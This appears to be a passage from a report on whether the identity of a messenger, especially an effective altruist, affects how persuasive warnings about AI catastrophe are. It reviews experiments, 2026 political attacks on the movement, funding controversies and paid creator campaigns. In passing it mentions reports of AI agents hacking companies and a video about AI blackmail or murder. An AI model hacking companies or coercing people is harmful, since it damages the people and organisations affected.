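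This would make sense if conservatives distrusted the three executives, because listeners can judge an incident without trusting the person describing it. But Engagious did not assign people to the messages at random, and it also changed other parts of the script, for instance by acknowledging in the second version that the risks sounded like science fiction. The incident may also have been better evidence than a prediction, whoever described it.

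### Experiments that change the messenger

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with 2,142 Americans. Some read about AI's environmental benefits and others about its environmental harms, in a text from either a scientist or a journalist. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from –100 (negative) to +100 (positive).

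| Message | Change when the source was a scientist | Change when the source was a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 points | +20.7 points |
| AI harms the environment | –28.4 points | –30.4 points |

The text's content mattered far more than who delivered it. The source significantly affected only one of the many other outcomes, which was how much people wanted a refrigerator with AI in it.

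The experiment is less informative about policy questions. The negative text raised support for regulating AI companies by 7.6 points when it came from a scientist. If the groups were equal in size, the combined result for both sources implies a rise of about 3.3 points for the journalist. The margin of error on this 4.3-point gap is about 6 points, so the scientist could have been anywhere from 2 points less persuasive to 10 points more.

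The two sources were also similar. The journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so readers could trust the science in either case, and neither source belonged to a group that most people dislike. The environmental effects of AI are easier to check than a prediction about human extinction. The result suggests that the source's profession matters little on an ordinary topic, but it does not rule out a penalty for a distrusted group making an extreme claim.

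Other experiments vary the message but not the speaker. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), for example, people gave their views before and after reading one of five sets of material. Four sets differed in the type of AI they covered and whether they described it in human terms, and the fifth contained articles about severe, large-scale risks. This design could test whether alarming material changes opinions, but not whether the author's identity matters.

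Messages about extinction may do badly whoever delivers them. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to relate to a danger outside their own experience. So if an effective altruist gets a poor response to a talk about extinction, a nurse or a farmer giving the same talk might have got the same response.

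No published experiment appears to test whether a warning about AI catastrophe persuades the public less when it comes from an effective altruist.

A researcher who ran such an experiment with the public would need to explain the label to some participants, because so few would recognise it. Everyone could read the same prediction of extinction, with one of five descriptions of the author:

- a teacher from the reader's own state
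- a person with no stated affiliation
- an effective altruist, with no explanation
- an effective altruist, with a short description of the movement
- an effective altruist, with the same description and a sentence about Bankman-Fried

The teacher would provide the in-group comparison, though the researcher would have to check that readers did not think a teacher knew less about AI. The other four descriptions would separate the effects of the unfamiliar words, the movement's ideas and the scandal. Under the same assumptions as for the Harvard experiment, detecting a 3-point difference between any two descriptions would take about 393 people for each, or 1,965 in all. That is about a third as many as took part in the 2025 Pulse survey.

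## Political attacks that name the group and campaigns that use other speakers

Listeners who have never heard of effective altruism can't hold it against a speaker, but the movement's opponents can tell them about it. The Trump administration started doing this in September 2026, a week after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had put AI risk in the news. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on Twitter. Emil Michael, an under secretary there, blamed the push for AI safety on a "pretty dystopian" ideology, and Trump called the idea of AI taking over a hoax. *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026) reports that an account linked to the department added on 16 September that the United States would "NEVER be an effective altruist country".

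A political adviser to Trump then wrote a memo that circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that the adviser accused effective altruists of putting shrimp before families and foreigners before citizens, and named Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as one of the people who built the movement's network.

### Older names for the same people

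Critics had been naming the group for three years by then. In 2023 the philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined "TESCREAL", an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Mathur explains that Torres and Gebru saw these as overlapping subcultures with shared traditions and assumptions. Several of them are enthusiastic about remaking humanity through technology, so the label groups people who warn about AI with people who are eager for it. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) calls effective altruism a dangerous cult and warns that Anthropic's stock market flotation will bring the movement billions of dollars. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because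 it justified their hoarding of wealth.

On the right, the investor David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "regulatory capture", or getting the government to write rules that suit one company (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). A month later he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist donors. In September 2026 Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* compared AI safety experts to a "censorship industry" and pointed out that the head of METR, which tests AI models, had argued for open borders. Conservative readers can infer from that opinion which political side METR's head is on, though it has no bearing on METR's tests.

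Left-wing audiences hear that effective altruists are friends of billionaires, while conservative audiences hear that they are globalist liberals. Each description has some basis. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cite a 2024 survey in which 70 percent of effective altruists leaned left, about 69 percent were men, 75 percent were white and the average age was 32. An advocate could be an outsider to both audiences, for different reasons.

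### Money, influence and disclosure

Politico made the most detailed case about money in October 2023, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Open Philanthropy, funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. It paid them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Politico says Open Philanthropy effectively created. The three senators closest to the majority leader on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

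Open Philanthropy had also provided nearly all the funding, $97 million, for a technology think tank at Georgetown University. In 2023 it gave more than $15 million to RAND, another think tank that advises the government. RAND's chief executive had recently joined a trust that helps to oversee Anthropic, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic early on. Critics feared that these people would steer Congress towards licences for advanced AI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said licensing would entrench the leading companies and distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and other present harms.

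The complaint about disclosure came from people who work on government ethics. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought paying fellows through Horizon suggested an attempt to hide the link to Open Philanthropy. Politico also obtained an email in which a RAND researcher shared a licensing proposal and asked recipients to keep the document and its authorship off the public internet. RAND said the proposal was not yet final.

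Most of the people and organisations Politico named denied that anyone was buying opinions:

- Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said it had no active role in choosing, training or placing the fellows, and that it also funds people who don't share its worries.
- Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the fellowship does not select for belief in long-term risks.
- Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy.
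- Levine argued that rules for the most advanced models would cost the biggest companies most, and so give smaller ones an advantage. Many experts disagree.

There is strong evidence that funding was concentrated, which none of these replies disputes, but the evidence of concealment is mixed. Politico took many of its facts from pages that Horizon and Open Philanthropy had published, but a lobbyist who met a fellow in a senator's office would not have had those pages at hand. According to a 2022 Open Philanthropy document, the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks. This fits poorly with Zwetsloot's account, although the same document said it valued ideological diversity.

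The charge of greed is weaker. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark opposed licensing rules in June 2023, an unlikely move for a company that wanted those rules to protect it. When Sacks revived the charge in 2025, Clark called it "perplexing", according to The Decoder. But sincere people can still go easy on their friends. In the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised the company's safety practices, denied that advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies, but said many of them risked being "too cozy" with those companies.

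Sacks went further and claimed that the money explains why Americans distrust AI. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that Sacks relied on two sources. One was research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traces more than $1 billion for work on existential risk to a few donors. The other was a poll in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents but only 39 percent of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which are not what the donors talk about. This is a good objection, because if the donors' money had shaped public opinion, we would expect the public to share their main fear, but the Seismic Foundation found that people ranked existential risk below their other concerns about AI.

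People who only collect data can also come under suspicion because of their funding. After the AI Impacts survey of researchers appeared in January 2024, some AI researchers suggested that its effective altruist funders had influenced its questions about extinction. Katja Grace, who led the survey, told Scientific American that this criticism was "probably hard to head off" and that she could perhaps denounce effective altruism. She also said she had written a long piece on the arguments against AI causing extinction.

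### A group and a motive in one name

Calling a speaker an effective altruist identifies the speaker as a member of a different group and suggests a motive for giving the warning whether or not it is true. In the White House memo, the references to shrimp and foreigners signal the group difference, and the claims about donors and regulatory capture suggest the motive. Unlike suspicion of a stake alone, a wish to avoid a group can drive listeners away from a speaker's position. An attack that both signals a group difference and suggests a motive could therefore do more damage than evidence of a conflict of interest.

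Concentrated funding also makes agreement among speakers weaker evidence. The listener in the earlier examples starts out thinking a position has a 30 percent chance of being right, and one disinterested speaker's support has a likelihood ratio of 4. Three think tanks that reached the same conclusion independently would have a combined ratio of 64 and raise the estimate to about 96 percent. If the listener learns that one donor chose all three because they agreed with the donor, they count as little more than one speaker, and the estimate is about 63 percent. Choosing speakers who already agree is enough to make their agreement uninformative, even if the donor changed nobody's mind.

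A listener who can't judge the technical arguments can reasonably ask who pays the speaker and who pays the speaker's critics. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected over 10,000 tweets from dozens of accounts and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a doomer cult. All nine became much more common just after Coxon resigned. Many of the accounts had ties to the White House, to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz or to industry campaign groups. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president back one of these groups, Leading the Future (Transformer, *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight*).

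Johnston chose accounts that were promoting the attacks, so his data can't show what share of all such criticism comes from the industry. The timing is also consistent with people reacting to the news. He acknowledges that some of the critics have no known industry ties and that AI safety groups are themselves well funded.

### Denying the label and defending the movement

People at Anthropic have mostly responded by denying that they belong to the effective altruism movement. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told *Wired* in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term, and her brother Dario has insisted that he is not a member. Daniela is married to Holden Karnofsky, a prominent effective altruist, and the memo presented connections like this as "The Anthropic knot". A denial may look like concealment to anyone who knows about the marriage, though it might persuade people who don't.

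Effective altruists have defended the movement instead. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, Singer (2026) points to charities that the evaluator GiveWell expects to save over 340,000 lives. In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, says that global health has received much more money than AI for many years. A Canadian member, Shanil Wijesinghe, told the same reporter that effective altruism is based on values, not identity. Members may see it that way, but whether a speaker belongs to an out-group depends on how the listener sees them.

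A better reputation for effective altruism would not necessarily help its members who warn about AI. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, argues that the public is judging the movement by its loudest minority, and that many members, even in AI safety, don't believe AI will kill everyone. A listener who accepts this may think better of effective altruists in general but worse of those who predict extinction, whose view now seems unusual even within their own group.

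### Telling people that ChatGPT favours the other party

Nobody appears to have measured how much the attacks reduce an effective altruist's influence, but an experiment on chatbots shows what a political label can do. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant discussed one such belief with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue for the economists' view truthfully. Before the conversation, participants saw one of four screens:

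- a blank screen
- a note that ChatGPT has biases, in no particular direction, which AI companies try to correct
- a warning that its training data favoured the party the participant opposed
- the same warning with information about the possible politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party

On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points after the blank screen, 0.93 after the simple warning and 0.86 after the stronger warning with the photograph. The stronger warning therefore cut persuasion by 28 percent (confidence interval 16 to 40), and the simple warning cut it by 23 percent. The stronger warning also cut the share of people who completely reversed their opinion from 34 percent to 22 percent. Both warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than the note about undirected bias, so people were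 not just reacting to the word "bias". However, that note also mentioned efforts to correct the problem, which may have reassured people.

People who got the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, which suggests that they were defending their side and not merely giving less weight to a doubtful source. But ChatGPT still had 72 percent of its usual effect on them, whereas a strict reading of self-categorization theory predicts that it would have none.

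The experiment is only an analogy for attacks on effective altruists. A chatbot has not chosen a movement, and people's friends and neighbours would not think less of them for agreeing with it. Nearly all Americans know what the two parties are and many feel strongly about them, whereas few knew what effective altruism was when Rethink Priorities asked in 2025. The participants also had a whole conversation with ChatGPT about questions on which economists broadly agree, but experts disagree about the chance of human extinction.

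The warnings in the experiment also came from researchers, who matched them to each person's politics. Trump's officials cannot tailor their attacks on effective altruism in this way. Republicans who hear the attacks may become more suspicious of it, while Democrats may take them as a recommendation. Suppose, with invented figures, that an effective altruist's speech used to move everyone 6 points, and that after the attacks it moves Republicans 4.3 points and Democrats 7.7. With equal numbers of each, the national average would still be 6, even though the speaker had lost more than a quarter of their influence with Republicans.

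### Opinion after the attacks began

Nolan and Forlini cite September's Politico poll and note that anti-AI sentiment seems to have grown since the administration began its campaign. In early October, Ortutay and Sanders reported that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) describes a poll in which over 90 percent considered AI guardrails at least somewhat important.

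These figures make it unlikely that the attacks have persuaded most Americans to stop worrying about AI. They don't show that the attacks backfired, because Coxon's resignation and reports of AI agents hacking companies were raising concern in the same weeks. Concern might have risen further without the attacks. The polls also didn't measure opinions of the people who warn about AI, and someone can worry about AI and still distrust effective altruists.

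In one reported case, a speaker's perceived strangeness kept him from being heard at all. Months before the memo, some of Anthropic's staff asked about a meeting between Dario Amodei and Trump. White House officials advised against it because, one of them told Curi and Caputo, Amodei was "a little too weird" for the president. Anthropic was also in a serious dispute with the administration that year, so his perceived strangeness may not have been the only reason. Experiments in which everyone hears the speech would not measure this kind of penalty.

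### Creators with audiences of their own

Advocates can try to avoid the problem by finding speakers the audience already trusts. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in 2026 for about a dozen experienced online creators, including former climate activists and someone who used to make videos about novels. During the programme, 60 percent of their content had to be about AI's impact on society. It did not have to be about extinction, so a video about automation at work would count.

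The newspaper doesn't name the fellowship's funders, but it describes payments by two other organisations with similar aims. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month, and ControlAI, a British non-profit, pays established creators to make or host videos.

These creators reach more people. The videos on ControlAI's own channel had just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration had 1.6 million, about 200 times as many. Even if each view of the collaboration were only a hundredth as persuasive, it would have had twice the effect of the channel's videos. But view counts don't show whether anyone changed their mind, or whether viewers would have responded differently to an effective altruist with the same script.

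The message often changes along with the speaker. Janet Oganah, a fellow whose audience is about 70 percent women and includes many people in East Africa and the African diaspora, talks about AI mainly in connection with jobs. The YouTuber Hank Green, whose science channel carried an episode that ControlAI sponsored, says he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us. One video by Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI risk, flopped at first but got 10 million views after he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title. The speaker was the same both times, so his identity doesn't explain the difference.

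### Allies who were not hired

Some well-known people outside the AI safety community have also called for controls on AI. The Future of Life Institute's Ben Cumming lists the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader among those who endorsed a declaration on AI policy. Labour unions and a conservative think tank signed it too. Sanders also appeared in a viral video about superhuman AI with Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who now runs a research non-profit.

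Conservatives should impose no identity penalty on Bannon, because he belongs to their group. But the declaration's priorities include keeping humans in charge and making AI companies accountable, which most Americans already support. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that the new allies don't necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears. An ally who makes only the popular demands also avoids the penalty for expressing an unpopular view. To learn whether insiders make an unpopular view more persuasive, we would need to compare how conservatives respond to Bannon and to an effective altruist when both predict extinction.

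Allies like Bannon may also be more convincing than paid creators because they oppose politicians their audience likes. Under Kelley's augmenting principle, listeners would infer that a Trump supporter who criticises Trump's AI policy has strong reasons. Clergy could have an advantage with religious listeners, as a reverend did in Harrison and Michelson's experiments on same-sex marriage, though that topic is very different from AI.

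The AI industry's political funders similarly match messages to audiences. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examines ads from super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums. One ad praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting Trump's movement, and another praised a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Voters who saw both ads might distrust them.

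### When the audience learns who paid

A paid creator keeps the advantage of being an insider only while the audience believes the opinion is the creator's own. Opponents therefore have good reason to publicise the payments. Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* already accuses the movement's donors of hiding their aims behind front groups.

Naming the sponsor at the start could be better than waiting for someone else to do it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a creator's video moves viewers 6 points if nobody knows about the payment and 5 points if the creator announces it. If the creator says nothing, viewers who find out later return to their original opinion. Saying nothing then has a smaller average effect than announcing the payment if more than one in six viewers finds out. That share is even lower if those viewers also stop trusting the creator's other videos.

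No experiment appears to have tested this with videos about AI risk. The closest evidence comes from experiments that labeled the source before people heard the argument. The AI label in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment reduced persuasion by roughly a tenth, which could have been chance, while DiGiuseppe and Robison's stronger warning reduced it by 28 percent. This suggests that a plain statement of who paid might make a creator less persuasive, but by a smaller amount than an opponent's hostile description of the same payment. However, the results are uncertain enough that the two kinds of label could be equally harmful, and neither experiment involved a person the audience already knew and liked.

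A researcher could test it by randomly showing a creator's regular viewers one of four versions of the same video: one that doesn't mention a sponsor, one in which the creator names the sponsor at the start, one that ends with a neutral note about the sponsor, and one that ends with an opponent's account of the payment. The researcher could then ask viewers about AI and their trust in the creator, that day and again a month later, to see whether the warning's influence and trust in the creator fall together. Some viewers might keep the opinion but trust the creator less.
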